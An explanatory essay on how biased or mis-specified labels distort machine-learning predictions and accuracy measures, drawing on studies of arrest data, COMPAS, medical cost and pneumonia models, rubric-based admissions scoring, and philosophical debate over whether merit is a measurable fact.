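Developers often give a model every feature they have, assuming it will ignore the useless ones. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, by Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, shows that when the label is biased, adding a feature can improve predictions of the label but worsen predictions of the decision criterion.

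The main example is neighbourhood and arrest, simplified here with invented numbers. A city has two districts of equal size. In each, half the residents commit four offences a year and half commit eight, and every year a quarter of the people at each rate switch to the other. Police make an arrest for half of all offences in the heavily policed east and a quarter of those in the west. The example compares two people, one from each district, who each had two arrests last year.

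| District | Offences last year | Expected offences next year | Expected arrests next year |
|---|---|---|---|
| East | 4 | 5 | 2.5 |
| West | 8 | 7 | 1.75 |

The person in the west must have committed more offences to have the same two arrests, and will probably commit more next year. But the person in the east will probably be arrested more often that year, because the police there catch more offenders. A model given the district will correctly predict more arrests in the east, and a court that reads its scores as the risk of reoffending will jail the wrong person. A model given only the past arrests will score both people the same, which is a smaller mistake.

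Zanger-Tishler and colleagues analyse a more general version. Let *α* be the effect of neighbourhood on arrests, *γ* the effect of behaviour on arrests, and *δ* the persistence of behaviour over time. If neighbourhood has no effect on behaviour, the covariance between neighbourhood and future behaviour among people with the same arrest record is −*αγδ*. (Covariance is positive when two quantities tend to rise together and negative when one tends to fall as the other rises.) With all three parameters at 0.4, neighbourhood has a covariance of −0.064 with future behaviour but about +0.31 with future arrests.

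They derive a sign condition from this kind of case. Suppose that, among people who are alike on all the other features, the new feature correlates positively with the label and negatively with the criterion, or the reverse. Leaving it out then gives better predictions of the criterion. The same holds if the feature is uncorrelated with the criterion but still changes the predictions. The condition assumes that the prediction is a linear function of the new feature and that error is the average squared difference between the prediction and the criterion.

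The proof starts from two models trained on the same label. Let Ŷ₁ = E[*Y* | *X*] be the simple model's prediction and Ŷ₂ = E[*Y* | *X*, *Z*] the prediction with the extra feature *Z*. Among people with the same *X*, the values of Ŷ₂ differ but average to Ŷ₁. Expanding the squared errors against *Y*\* and subtracting gives:

E[(Ŷ₂ − *Y*\*)²] − E[(Ŷ₁ − *Y*\*)²] = E[Var(Ŷ₂ | *X*)] − 2E[Cov(Ŷ₂, *Y*\* | *X*)]

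The variance term is the error added by giving different scores to people whom the simple model scores alike. The covariance term reduces the error, but only if those with higher scores tend to have higher values of the criterion. If the covariance is zero or negative, nothing offsets the added error, and the simple model has the lower error.

In the linear case, the equation implies that including *Z* improves predictions of the criterion only if its covariance with the criterion has the same sign as its covariance with the label and is more than half as large. A feature that is positively related to both arrest and offending therefore passes the sign test, but including it can still make predictions of offending worse if it is strongly related to arrest and only weakly related to offending.

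A developer can calculate the covariance with the label but usually has to guess the covariance with the criterion. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues show that this guess can determine whether a model should include a feature. They studied 25,918 felony arrest cases from a large American county, with real rearrests as the label and simulated reoffending as the criterion. Leaving out the neighbourhood improved the AUC for reoffending when they assumed that people arrested in heavily policed areas were less likely to reoffend than others of the same age and record. Including it was better when they assumed these people were sufficiently more likely to reoffend. Nobody observed the actual offences, so the study can't determine which assumption is right for that county.

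Their test on health data includes a measure of the criterion, which is whether a patient had at least three chronic diseases the following year. The data are artificial records that Obermeyer's team released from their study of medical spending, made to imitate the real ones while protecting patients' privacy. The researchers trained two models to predict future costs, one with 150 predictors covering current health, past costs and demographic details such as race, and the other with only the 128 on current health. They then counted how many of the patients each model selected had three or more chronic diseases the following year. At every programme size tested, the smaller model found more of these patients, and more of the patients it selected were Black. Past costs are very useful for predicting future costs, but they also help the model find people who spend a lot relative to how ill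 they are.

### Why random errors are different

The usual advice to include everything is sound when the errors in the label are independent of the features. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues prove this for a label *Y* = *Y*\* + *S*, where *S* is random noise unrelated to *X* and *Z*. The model then estimates:

E[*Y* | *X*, *Z*] = E[*Y*\* | *X*, *Z*] + E[*S*]

The noise adds the same constant to everyone's prediction, so a feature that helps to predict the label also helps to predict the criterion.

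Yes-or-no labels behave similarly if every label is equally likely to be wrong. Suppose a clerk reverses the label on one record in fifty at random. A person whose true probability of being a good employee is *p* then gets a positive label with probability 0.98*p* + 0.02(1 − *p*), or 0.02 + 0.96*p*. This moves the scores slightly towards the middle but keeps everyone in the same order. With enough records, the company would still hire the right people.

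### Scoring applications against a rubric

To apply the sign condition, a developer must know which features carry the bias. Isley and colleagues start with no information and add only what admissions staff consider relevant, rather than removing suspicious information from the embeddings.

The researchers worked with the staff to write a rubric of 396 items. Most come from transcripts, such as the number of quantitative courses and the grade in microeconomics. Others cover how clear the essays are, how long an applicant worked in different sectors and how strongly the referees endorsed the applicant. A language model read each application and filled in the items, and the researchers trained a model on these values, which they call rubric embeddings. The values still contained some information about gender, but a model could predict gender from them with an AUC of only 61.7 percent.

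The rubric model's audit bias stayed close to zero no matter how large an advantage the researchers gave men. It also admitted classes with higher original scores and a better balance of men and women than the alternatives they tested. As the bias in the labels grew, a model that combined the rubric with the text embeddings predicted the biased labels more accurately than the rubric model did, but the original scores less accurately.

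The equation from *Risk scores* explains the difference. If the rubric contains everything the admissions officers consider, then among applicants with the same rubric values, the rest of the embedding is unrelated to the original score. The covariance term is then zero but the variance term remains, so adding the embeddings can only increase the error.

The experiment favours the rubric, because the rubric's items came from the scoring guide that officers used for the original scores. The researchers partly addressed this problem with a further test, in which they replaced the officers' scores with first-year grades in quantitative courses for students who entered in 2024, and again added a bias towards men. The rubric model chose students with better actual grades than the embedding model did. But the test could include only admitted students, whom staff had presumably chosen for qualities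 that the rubric measures.

A rubric offers less protection when the bias is tied to a legitimate qualification. The researchers tested this by raising the scores of business, economics and engineering majors, who were mostly men, and lowering everyone else's. The rubric model still passed the audit for gender and admitted more women than the embedding model. But as the advantage grew, the original scores of the students it admitted fell, eventually below those of the students the embedding model admitted. A student's major was one of the rubric items, so the model could easily learn to overvalue the favoured subjects. The researchers had also exempted the rubric items from the usual penalty on large weights, which made this easier still.

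Bias can also come from the items being scored. If referees praise men more warmly than equally good women, an accurate score of how strongly a letter endorses a candidate will favour men. The gender audit will not detect this because it changes the pronouns in a letter but not its warmth.

Little is known about whether rubrics work as well elsewhere, though the same group tried one on language models. Developers often train chatbots with a reward model, which learns from judgements about which of two answers is better and then scores new answers. In *From Constitutions to Control*, Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) had chatbots recommend one of two jobs, one held mostly by women and the other mostly by men. They altered the judgements to increasingly favour the job that matched the stereotype for the person's gender. Chatbots trained with ordinary reward models then followed the stereotype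 more often, including when they recommended films. The altered judgements made little difference when the rewards were based on a rubric. One rubric item covered treating men and women differently but did not record which of them benefited, so the reward model had no direct way to learn the stereotype.

### Input proxies across several datasets

Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, tested whether biased labels do more harm in datasets with strong input proxies, meaning features that reveal group membership. They used seven datasets, one of them twice with different groups, and measured proxy strength by how well a model could predict a person's group from the other features. They then changed a share of the disadvantaged group's positive labels to negative in the training data, but left the test data unchanged.

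The table shows the gap in true positive rates, which is how much more often the model correctly identified positive cases in the advantaged group than in the disadvantaged group. A gap of 0.08 is eight percentage points.

| What the model predicts, and the groups | Proxy strength (AUC) | Gap with original labels | Gap with 20% changed | Gap with all changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disease in chest X-rays, by gender | 0.998 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.48 |
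| High income, by marital status | 0.989 | 0.36 | 0.43 | 0.63 |
| Low violent crime in a community, by race | 0.985 | 0.33 | 0.39 | 0.67 |
| High income, by gender | 0.935 | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.55 |
| Skin conditions, by skin type | 0.895 | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Good credit risk, by age | 0.794 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| No reoffending (COMPAS data), by race | 0.694 | 0.17 | 0.21 | 0.15 |
| Employment, by race | 0.682 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.09 |

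Changing all the labels widened the gap by at least 0.27 in the four datasets with the strongest proxies but hardly affected it in the two with the weakest. These datasets differ in many other ways, so the comparison is suggestive at best. Ceccon and colleagues got better evidence by repeatedly removing the feature most closely related to gender from one dataset, the income data. As they removed more features, changing the labels had less and less effect on the gap.

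Weak proxies for group membership spread the harm from biased labels across both groups, so a smaller gap between the groups does not mean that the model has recovered from the bias. In the employment, credit and COMPAS data, changing the disadvantaged group's labels also made the model miss more positive cases in the advantaged group. The same thing happened in the invented company when CVs revealed nothing about group membership, and everyone's score fell to 0.4.

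The original labels in these datasets may also be wrong. The COMPAS data, for example, rely on official records of reoffending, so the experiment shows the effect of adding bias to any errors already in the labels.

Ceccon and colleagues also tested whether including the disadvantaged group in the training data helps when some of its labels are wrong. When they changed a fifth of the group's positive labels, leaving the group out gave a smaller average gap in six of the eight comparisons, but in most of them the difference was smaller than the variation between training runs. The difference was clearest for income by marital status, where leaving out unmarried people reduced the gap by 0.13, though it also reduced the gap by 0.07 with the original labels.

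## What accuracy measured on biased labels shows

Researchers who add bias to a set of labels can test the resulting model against the original labels. An employer whose records were biased from the start has no unbiased labels to use, so it tests its model on more records of the same kind. Any error that the model shares with those records then counts as a correct prediction in the accuracy figure.

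### Two models for the same applicants

The invented company's records are correct for all of its 1,000 applicants except 100 of the 250 good applicants in group B. Suppose the company is choosing between two models. Model 1 copies the records exactly. Model 2 predicts true quality with 95 percent accuracy in every subgroup, including the 100 mislabeled applicants.

Model 1 agrees with all 1,000 labels, so its measured accuracy is 100 percent. But it repeats all 100 errors in the records, so its true accuracy is 90 percent. It misses 40 percent of the good applicants in group B (100/250) and none of those in group A.

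The calculation for Model 2 takes more steps. The half-people in the table are averages.

| Applicants | Number | Label | Model 2 agrees with the label | Model 2 is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, good | 250 | Good | 237.5 | 237.5 |
| Group A, not good | 250 | Not good | 237.5 | 237.5 |
| Group B, good and marked as good | 150 | Good | 142.5 | 142.5 |
| Group B, good but not marked as good | 100 | Not good | 5 | 95 |
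| Group B, not good | 250 | Not good | 237.5 | 237.5 |
| Total | 1,000 | | 860 | 950 |

Model 2 correctly classifies 95 of the 100 good applicants who are mislabelled in the records, and each of the 95 counts as a mistake on the test. Its measured accuracy is therefore 86 percent, although its true accuracy is 95 percent. A company that relied on the test would choose Model 1, whose measured accuracy is 14 points higher but whose true accuracy is 5 points lower. Even a perfect model would score only 90 percent, because its predictions would differ from every wrong label.

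With a yes-or-no label, a prediction agrees with the label when both are right or both are wrong:

measured accuracy = P(both right) + P(both wrong)

Measured accuracy is 100 percent for Model 1 (90 plus 10) and 86 percent for Model 2 (85.5 plus 0.5). Measured and true accuracy can therefore differ by at most the share of labels that are wrong, which gives a rough way to check whether a lead on the test is large enough to trust. If a tenth of the labels are wrong, each model's true accuracy is within 10 points of its measured accuracy, so a lead of more than 20 points would show that the leading model is truly more accurate. Model 1's lead of 14 points is too small to show this.

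### Why random errors keep the models in order

Suppose instead that the company's records had no bias, but a careless clerk reversed each label with probability *e*. A model with true accuracy *a* agrees with a label if the model is right and the clerk left the label alone, or if the model is wrong and the clerk reversed it:

measured accuracy = *a*(1 − *e*) + (1 − *a*)*e* = *e* + *a*(1 − 2*e*)

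If *e* is 0.1, a model with a true accuracy of 90 percent scores 82 percent, and one with a true accuracy of 95 percent scores 86 percent. Both scores are too low, but the more accurate model still scores higher. The ranking stays correct whenever *e* is below one half, because 1 − 2*e* is then positive. *Noisy Early Stopping for Noisy Labels* (2024) proves the same result for labels with more than two categories. It also covers error rates that vary from case to case, as long as the variation is uncorrelated with which cases the model gets right.

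In both situations, a tenth of the labels are wrong and Model 2 scores 86 percent. But a model that is truly 90 percent accurate scores 82 percent if its errors are unrelated to the errors in the labels, and 100 percent if they are the same errors. The ranking of two models becomes unreliable when one shares more of the labels' errors than the other, which is likely if it was trained on the records the labels come from.

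Label errors affect the AUC in a similar way. If positive and negative cases are equally common and each label is wrong with probability *p*, the measured AUC is AUC × (1 − 2*p*) + *p*, according to *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (2025). When *p* is 0.1, a true AUC of 0.9 is measured as 0.82, while random guessing still gives 0.5.

Chatbot developers face the ranking problem when they use one language model to grade the answers of others. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) notes that comparing two models this way is more fragile than estimating the accuracy of one. Developers can use a sample of human grades to correct for the judge's errors, but the correction may be more accurate for one model than the other. If the judge favours long answers, a correction calculated from a terse model's answers will leave a wordy model's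 score too high.

### More test data and the same bias

Accuracy measured on 1,000 applicants has some sampling error, because another 1,000 would give a slightly different result. For Model 2, the usual 95 percent margin is about 2.2 points either side of 86 percent. With 100,000 applicants, it shrinks to about 0.2 points. But if the new records also miss 40 percent of the good applicants in group B, the larger test will still give about 86 percent, although the true accuracy is 95 percent. The margins that developers publish with their accuracy figures usually cover only sampling error.

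Calibration has the same weakness. A model that gives everyone in group B a score of 0.3 is perfectly calibrated on the company's records, although half of the group are good. In a simulation in *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025), increasing the bias in one group's labels left the predictions calibrated to those labels but made them less and less calibrated to the true values.

Developers often correct a badly calibrated model by adjusting its scores until they match the labels. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) warns that this can worsen calibration to the truth. If a model gave everyone in group B the correct score of 0.5, it would seem overconfident against the labels, and the adjustment would lower the score to 0.3.

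### Bounds on the true error rates

The company's true figures are known only because they were invented. With real data, researchers can still estimate how far the true figures could be from the measured ones if a given number of labels were wrong. In *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels*, Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova (2020) do this for models that predict rearrest. They call people who reoffend without being caught "hidden recidivists".

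Let *p* with two subscripts be a share of all defendants. The first subscript is the label (1 for rearrested) and the second is the prediction (1 for high risk), so *p*₁₀ is the share whom police rearrested although the model rated them low-risk. Let *α* be the share of all defendants who are hidden reoffenders. Of these, *α*₀ have a low-risk rating and *α*₁ a high-risk rating. Moving the hidden reoffenders to the row where they belong gives the true table:

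| | Rated low-risk | Rated high-risk |
|---|---|---|
| Did not reoffend (*Y*\* = 0) | *p*₀₀ − *α*₀ | *p*₀₁ − *α*₁ |
| Reoffended (*Y*\* = 1) | *p*₁₀ + *α*₀ | *p*₁₁ + *α*₁ |

The records contain the four *p* values but not *α*₀ or *α*₁. For a chosen total *α*, the true error rates are at their extremes when all the hidden reoffenders have the same rating. With an asterisk marking the true version of each rate, this gives the following bounds on the false positive rate (FPR), the false negative rate (FNR) and the positive predictive value (PPV):

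(*p*₀₁ − *α*) / (*p*₀₀ + *p*₀₁ − *α*) ≤ FPR\* ≤ *p*₀₁ / (*p*₀₀ + *p*₀₁ − *α*)

*p*₁₀ / (*p*₁₀ + *p*₁₁ + *α*) ≤ FNR\* ≤ (*p*₁₀ + *α*) / (*p*₁₀ + *p*₁₁ + *α*)

PPV ≤ PPV\* ≤ (*p*₁₁ + *α*) / (*p*₀₁ + *p*₁₁)

The formulas assume that enough people without a positive label have each rating to include all the hidden cases.

The bounds are wide for Group B. Of its 500 applicants, 100 are hidden good employees, so *α* is 0.2. Model 2 rejects 7.5 of the 150 applicants whom the records mark as good. If it accepted all 100 of the hidden ones, it would miss 3 percent of the group's good applicants (7.5/250). If it rejected all 100, it would miss 43 percent (107.5/250). The true figure is 5 percent. Model 1 rejects everyone whom the records mark as not good, including all 100 hidden good employees, so it misses exactly 40 percent. Someone who knew only how many labels were wrong therefore could not establish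 that Model 2 is better.

The range reduces to a single figure if we also assume that the records miss good employees at random, regardless of what the model predicts for them. The measured false negative rate is then correct, and the true positive predictive value is the measured value divided by the share of good employees whom the records identify. For Model 2 in group B, the measured value is 57 percent (142.5/250) and the records identify 60 percent of good employees, so the true value is 0.57/0.6, or 95 percent. The assumption fails for Model 1, because whether it accepts a good applicant depends entirely on whether the records identified that applicant as good.

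Fogliato and colleagues make two simplifying assumptions. They rule out wrongful arrests, so that every labelling error is a missed offence, and they treat the labels of Black defendants as correct. The hidden reoffenders are then all white, and *α* measures how much more often white offenders escape arrest. The bounds hold without the second assumption because they apply within each group separately, but the assumption affects every comparison between the groups. It fits drug offences better than robbery or assault, where police reports suggest that Black offenders escape arrest more often than white offenders.

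### What hidden reoffenders could do to the COMPAS results

In 2016, the news organisation ProPublica reported on COMPAS scores in Broward County, Florida. It found that Black defendants with no recorded reoffence were more likely than their white counterparts to have a high-risk rating, while white defendants with a recorded reoffence were more likely than their Black counterparts to have a low-risk rating. Critics of the report answered that the scores were well calibrated for both races. A popular view since then has been that the gaps in error rates result from different rearrest rates and would disappear if the groups reoffended equally often.

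Fogliato and colleagues tested this view by assuming that the two groups reoffended equally often and that police had missed some of the white reoffenders. Under these assumptions, undetected reoffenders make up 12 percent of white defendants. The measured false positive rate for white defendants was 23 percent, and the false negative rate was 48 percent. Counting the undetected reoffenders correctly would raise the false positive rate, bringing it closer to the rate for Black defendants, only if fewer than 23 percent of them were rated high-risk. It would lower the false negative rate, also bringing it closer to the rate for Black defendants, only if more than 52 percent were rated high-risk. These conditions cannot both hold, so at least one gap between the groups must be wider than it appears. If between 23 and 52 percent of the undetected reoffenders were rated high-risk, both gaps are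 wider.

The AUC is even less certain. The measured AUC was about 0.69 for defendants of both races. If 5 percent of white defendants were hidden reoffenders, the true AUC for white defendants could be between 0.63 and 0.76. At 12 percent, it could be between 0.51 (hardly better than guessing) and 0.84. The true AUC is lowest if the hidden reoffenders had the lowest scores among the defendants who were not rearrested, and highest if they had the highest scores in that group. Errors in the labels can therefore make a model look better or worse than it is.

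Very few wrong labels could overturn the finding that COMPAS scores are calibrated across races. Defendants with the same score, from 1 to 10, had similar rearrest rates whatever their race, and a standard statistical test found no significant difference (p = 0.49). Twenty defendants who reoffended without being rearrested would be enough to reverse that finding if all of them were white and had a score of 8, where the gap between the races was already largest. If such cases could make up only a small proportion of the defendants at each score, it would take 30, spread over scores 6 to 8.

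A model that appears miscalibrated may also turn out to be calibrated once hidden cases are counted. The researchers built their own tool from data on people sentenced in Pennsylvania between 2004 and 2006, and it seemed to overestimate the risk that white offenders would reoffend. If there were about 1,000 hidden white reoffenders, or 6.9 percent of all the white people who reoffended, the overestimate would disappear. If there were many more, the tool would be underestimating white offenders' risk.

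These are worst cases, and Fogliato and colleagues expect the real errors to be smaller. When they simulated several ways the chance of arrest might depend on a person's risk, the hidden reoffenders always had a mix of high and low scores, never the extreme concentration that produces the outer bounds. The test on rearrest data cannot show whether COMPAS is well or badly calibrated for reoffending, unless one is confident that police miss almost equal shares of both groups' offences.

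### Why fairness tests inherit the problem

Most tests of whether a model treats groups fairly compare error rates, which depend on the labels. The two hiring models show how misleading these tests can be when the labels are biased.

| | Measured, group A | Measured, group B | True, group A | True, group B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1, false negative rate | 0% | 0% | 0% | 40% |
| Model 1, false positive rate | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
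| Model 2, false negative rate | 5% | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Model 2, false positive rate | 5% | 31% | 5% | 5% |
| Model 2, positive predictive value | 95% | 57% | 95% | 95% |

Model 1 passes every test with identical results for both groups, although it rejects two-fifths of the good applicants in group B. Model 2 treats the groups identically but appears to accept unsuitable people from group B six times as often as from group A. An auditor who trusted the records would tell the company to set a stricter standard for group B.

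Selection rates are an exception because auditors can calculate them without labels. Model 1 accepts 50 percent of group A and 30 percent of group B. This gap should make an auditor suspicious, but it does not prove bias on its own.

Flawed labels in real data can distort a comparison between groups less dramatically. *Investigating Label Bias and Representational Sources of Age-Related Disparities in Medical Segmentation* (2025) examines a model that outlines structures in medical images. People had produced the dataset's labels partly with software, as with many datasets of this kind. Measured against these labels, the model's performance was 0.056 worse for young patients. The true gap was 0.040, so the labels exaggerated it by 40 percent.

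Boeschoten, van Kesteren and colleagues (2021), in *Achieving Fair Inference Using Error-Prone Outcomes*, used the artificial patient data from the study of medical spending to train a model that predicts costs. At the same score, Black patients had 0.96 more chronic conditions than white patients. The researchers then adjusted the model so that two patients who differed only in race would get the same predicted cost. The gap fell only to 0.58.

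### Accurate about which outcome

Even error-free labels can give a misleading accuracy figure. The philosopher of science Eran Tal calls the usual practice the "label-matching" conception of accuracy, on which a model is accurate to the extent that it reproduces reliable labels. Tal (2023), in *Target specification bias, counterfactual prediction, and algorithmic fairness in healthcare*, argues that doctors usually want to know what would happen to a patient under conditions that differ from the actual ones, which no label records.

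His main example comes from the 1990s, when the computer scientist Rich Caruana helped develop models for deciding which pneumonia patients a hospital should admit. A neural network predicted deaths well, with an AUC of 0.86. But another algorithm, which produced readable rules from the same data, learned the rule that asthma lowers a pneumonia patient's risk of dying. Doctors gave the likely explanation. Because asthma made pneumonia more dangerous, they often sent these patients straight to intensive care, and the extra treatment kept many of them alive.

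Suppose 5 percent of the asthmatic patients died after intensive care, 20 percent would have died with ordinary care, and 10 percent of other patients died with ordinary care. If the deaths were recorded correctly, a model that gives the asthmatic patients a risk of 5 percent and the others 10 percent is perfectly calibrated. A hospital could use it to forecast how many patients will die next winter, but using it to decide whom to admit would send home the patients most in need of a bed. The model's accuracy depends on whether its target is death under the care patients actually receive or death under equal care.

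Tal calls the gap between these two quantities target specification bias. He distinguishes it from proxy bias in a narrow sense, where the label is a different kind of thing from the target, as when cost stands in for illness. Here the label and the target are both deaths from pneumonia, so a hospital cannot solve the problem just by choosing a better label. Data on more patients from the same hospital would not reveal the bias, because the same doctors would still give asthmatic patients extra care.

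Tal argues that even an ideal set of labels is only a stand-in for the quantity the user needs to know. One could object that machine learning is only meant to predict what actually happens, and that a model which does so is accurate. Tal replies that this confuses the labels a developer intends to collect with the quantity the user needs to know.

Tal takes his alternative from metrology, the science of measurement. The official definition of the second refers to a caesium atom that nothing disturbs, a condition no laboratory can achieve. The dozen or so clocks that serve as primary standards therefore run at slightly different rates. Physicists estimate how far each clock departs from the definition, for instance by running it with different densities of caesium atoms and calculating what its rate would be at zero density. When they calibrate an ordinary clock against a primary standard,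 they include the standard's bias and uncertainty in their estimate of the ordinary clock's accuracy. He wants developers to report a medical model's accuracy in the same way, relative to the quantity doctors care about and with a margin for what remains unknown.

The proposal is sound in principle but much harder to carry out in a hospital than in a physics lab. Physicists can vary the density of atoms and have a well-tested theory of its effect. A hospital cannot withhold intensive care from asthmatic patients to see how many die, so its estimate would depend on assumptions that other experts might dispute. Tal accepts that methods for reporting such information are still at an early stage. He also notes that patients, doctors and insurers may specify the target differently, in which case the same model would need several accuracy figures.

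Accuracy measured by matching labels can be higher or lower than a model's accuracy from the decision-maker's point of view. Tal writes that it is higher, which is true for the pneumonia model, but Model 2 is more accurate than it appears when measured against the records.

### Predictions that come true because people act on them

Caruana's model learned from outcomes that doctors had already influenced. Once a hospital uses a model, the predictions also influence the outcomes, which can make a harmful model look accurate. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical hospital that gives radiotherapy to everyone with end-stage cancer. The treatment has side effects, so the hospital decides to reserve it for the patients likely to live longest. It trains a model to predict six-month survival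 from how fast a tumour grows. Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so the hospital stops treating them. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, which means the hospital has withdrawn it from the patients it was helping.

To see what happens to the AUC, suppose radiotherapy does nothing for 100 patients with slow-growing tumours but doubles six-month survival for 100 patients with fast-growing ones.

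| Who gets radiotherapy | Survivors, slow-growing tumours | Survivors, fast-growing tumours | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone (before the model) | 60 of 100 | 40 of 100 | 0.60 |
| Slow-growing tumours only (after) | 60 of 100 | 20 of 100 | 0.71 |

For a model with only two scores, the AUC is the average of the share of survivors who had the higher score and the share of deaths that had the lower score. Before the change, both shares were 60/100. Afterwards, with twenty more deaths within six months, they are 60/80 and 80/120, so the model separates survivors from the others better than before. Label errors do not explain the improvement, because the hospital has recorded every death correctly.

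A useful model can lower its own measured accuracy. Suppose 40 of 100 high-risk patients and 10 of 100 low-risk patients would have heart attacks without treatment. A hospital uses a model to identify the high-risk patients and gives them a drug that halves their risk. Twenty people avoid a heart attack, but the model's AUC falls from 0.70 to 0.60 because the two groups now have more similar outcomes. A hospital that judged the model by its AUC might withdraw it.

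Calibration is no better a test of whether a model helps. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that if a model is well calibrated both before and after a hospital starts using it, then either the hospital has not changed anyone's treatment or the changes had no effect. In the radiotherapy example, the model would predict that 40 percent of patients with fast-growing tumours survive, but only 20 percent now do. This miscalibration would alert the hospital that something had changed. But the heart attack model would become miscalibrated too, because its use had prevented half of the heart attacks it predicted for high-risk patients.

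The proofs cover a simple situation, with two kinds of patient and an old policy of treating either everyone or nobody. The researchers' simulations suggest that the problem does not require unusual conditions. Harmful models sometimes gained more than 0.1 in AUC, even without extreme treatment effects. The simulations do not show how often such harm happens in real hospitals.

The harm can last longer if the hospital treats the new outcomes as evidence. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* gives the example of ECMO, a scarce treatment in which a machine adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. Suppose a hospital refuses ECMO to patients whose predicted chance of survival is below 10 percent, and the model puts stem-cell transplant patients with severe lung failure in that group. Without ECMO, even fewer of them survive. If ECMO later improves enough to save such patients,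 the hospital will not find out, because it no longer gives them the treatment.

*The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* adds that a prediction can prevent doctors from learning even when it does not change the outcome. If they withdraw treatment from a patient who would have died anyway, the prediction was right, but the record looks the same as it would if treatment could have saved the patient. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* suggests giving less weight in training to outcomes that earlier predictions influenced. It also suggests using the records of patients whom doctors treated despite a poor prognosis, since these show what treatment can achieve.

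Van Amsterdam and colleagues consider a randomised trial, in which only some doctors have access to the model, the best way to find out whether it is safe to use. The hospital would then compare how the two groups of patients fared, which does not depend on how accurate the predictions were.

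## Whether qualities such as merit are facts that a label can match

The tables for the invented company had a column showing who was truly good, and every figure for true accuracy was calculated from it. With real people, even someone who knew everything about them might be unable to fill in that column. True accuracy is defined only if the decision criterion has a definite value for each person, and some criteria meet this condition much better than others.

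### From repaying a loan to deserving a place

Suppose again that an observer knows everything that has happened and what each possible decision would lead to. The table is ordered roughly from plain fact to value judgement.

| Quality | What the observer knows | What somebody still has to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Repaid a loan | The date and size of every payment | How late a payment must be to count as a default |
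| Committed an offence | What the person did and intended | How the law applies to borderline cases, such as whether force used in self-defence was reasonable |
| Needs care | The illness and what each treatment would do | How much benefit amounts to a need, and how less pain compares with a longer life |
| Is a good employee | Everything the person did at work, and its effects | Which effects count, how much each matters and how good is good enough |
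| Deserves a university place | The applicant's achievements, circumstances and prospects | Whether places should reward achievement, effort or promise |

Every row requires someone to decide something, so the rows differ only in degree. But a lender can define default with a short rule, such as being 90 days late, and then every past borrower either defaulted or did not. To write a rule for the last row, someone would have to decide what universities are for. Deserving a place also depends on who else applies, so the same applicant might deserve one of 100 places this year but not next year, when the competition is stronger.

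Even a plain fact such as loan repayment can lack a definite value for some people. An applicant the bank turned away never had a loan to repay. Whether she would have repaid one depends on its size and interest rate, and perhaps on luck, such as whether she would have lost her job. If luck matters, there may be a correct probability that she would have repaid, but no correct yes-or-no answer.

### Two managers who agree on the facts

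Ruth and Omar manage the same 100 salespeople and agree about what each one has done. They also agree on each person's marks out of ten for selling and for helping colleagues. One saleswoman gets 9 for selling and 3 for helping. Ruth gives selling 80 percent of the weight and Omar gives it 40 percent, and both call anyone with a weighted total of 6 or more a good employee.

Ruth: 0.8 × 9 + 0.2 × 3 = 7.8

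Omar: 0.4 × 9 + 0.6 × 3 = 5.4

So Ruth calls her a good employee and Omar does not. Suppose they agree about 70 of the 100 people, and of the other 30, Ruth alone calls 15 good and Omar alone calls 15 good. The company trains a model that copies Ruth's verdicts perfectly, so it agrees with Omar about 70 people. The model's accuracy depends on what kind of quality being a good employee is.

### Merit as a hidden fact

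One view is that being a good employee is as real as having an illness, only harder to observe. Exactly one manager is then wrong about each of the 30 people they disagree on, so Ruth or Omar must be wrong about at least 15. The model's true accuracy is 100 percent if Ruth is always right and 70 percent if Omar is. It could also be another figure, since both managers may be wrong about people they agree on. On this view, the model has a true accuracy even though the company doesn't know it, and the gap between label and merit is ordinary measurement error.

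One reason to think that qualities such as merit are facts is that people can often recognise a bad measure of a quality they cannot define. Jacobs and Wallach retell two cases from O'Neil's book *Weapons of Math Destruction*. Tim Clifford, a New York teacher with more than 26 years' experience, got a value-added score of 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next. Sarah Wysocki got a low score although her principal, her colleagues and her pupils' parents thought highly of her. People can doubt these scores without having a theory of good teaching, which suggests that how well someone teaches is a fact that a score can fail to match.

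But another explanation of the cases is that Clifford probably did not change that much by any sensible standard of teaching, so people with quite different standards can agree that something went wrong. They would still disagree about a teacher who gets excellent exam results but frightens the children.

Someone who believes in a hidden fact might ask more managers and average their totals, as one would average repeated measurements of a person's height. This works if each total is the true value plus a random error. Ruth and Omar differ in another way. Let *s* be the mark for selling, *h* the mark for helping and *w* the weight a manager gives to selling. As the company asks more managers, the average total approaches

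*w̄s* + (1 − *w̄*)*h*

where *w̄* is the average weight among the managers it asked. The saleswoman's average from Ruth and Omar is 6.6, which makes her good. If the company adds three managers who share Omar's weights, her average falls to 5.9 and she is no longer good, although nobody has learned anything new about her. Averaging removes slips in the marking but leaves the disagreement about weights.

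Even if one set of weights is correct, the company cannot use it to calculate an accuracy figure, because the only known ways to check a set of weights rely on further value judgements. A defender can still argue that a correct set exists and the managers have not found it, and some philosophers hold that moral claims state facts.

### Merit relative to a standard

Another view is that accuracy has no definite value until someone chooses a standard that specifies what counts, how much it counts and where the cut-off lies. On this view, the model is 100 percent accurate by Ruth's standard and 70 percent by Omar's, and neither figure is its real accuracy. This fits what personnel psychologists found when they looked for an "ultimate" criterion of job performance, and Tal's point that doctors, patients and insurers may need different accuracy figures for the same medical model.

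In *Can the science of well-being be objective?*, the philosopher of science Anna Alexandrova calls an empirical claim "mixed" if the definition of at least one of its variables presupposes a value judgement. Her examples include the claim that people with long commutes tend to have lower well-being. The claim that a model identifies good employees is also mixed by this definition. The choice of definition can change the finding. Kahneman and Deaton reported in 2010 that a high income improves how people evaluate their lives but not their emotional well-being, so whether money makes people better off depends on which of the two is used to define "better off".

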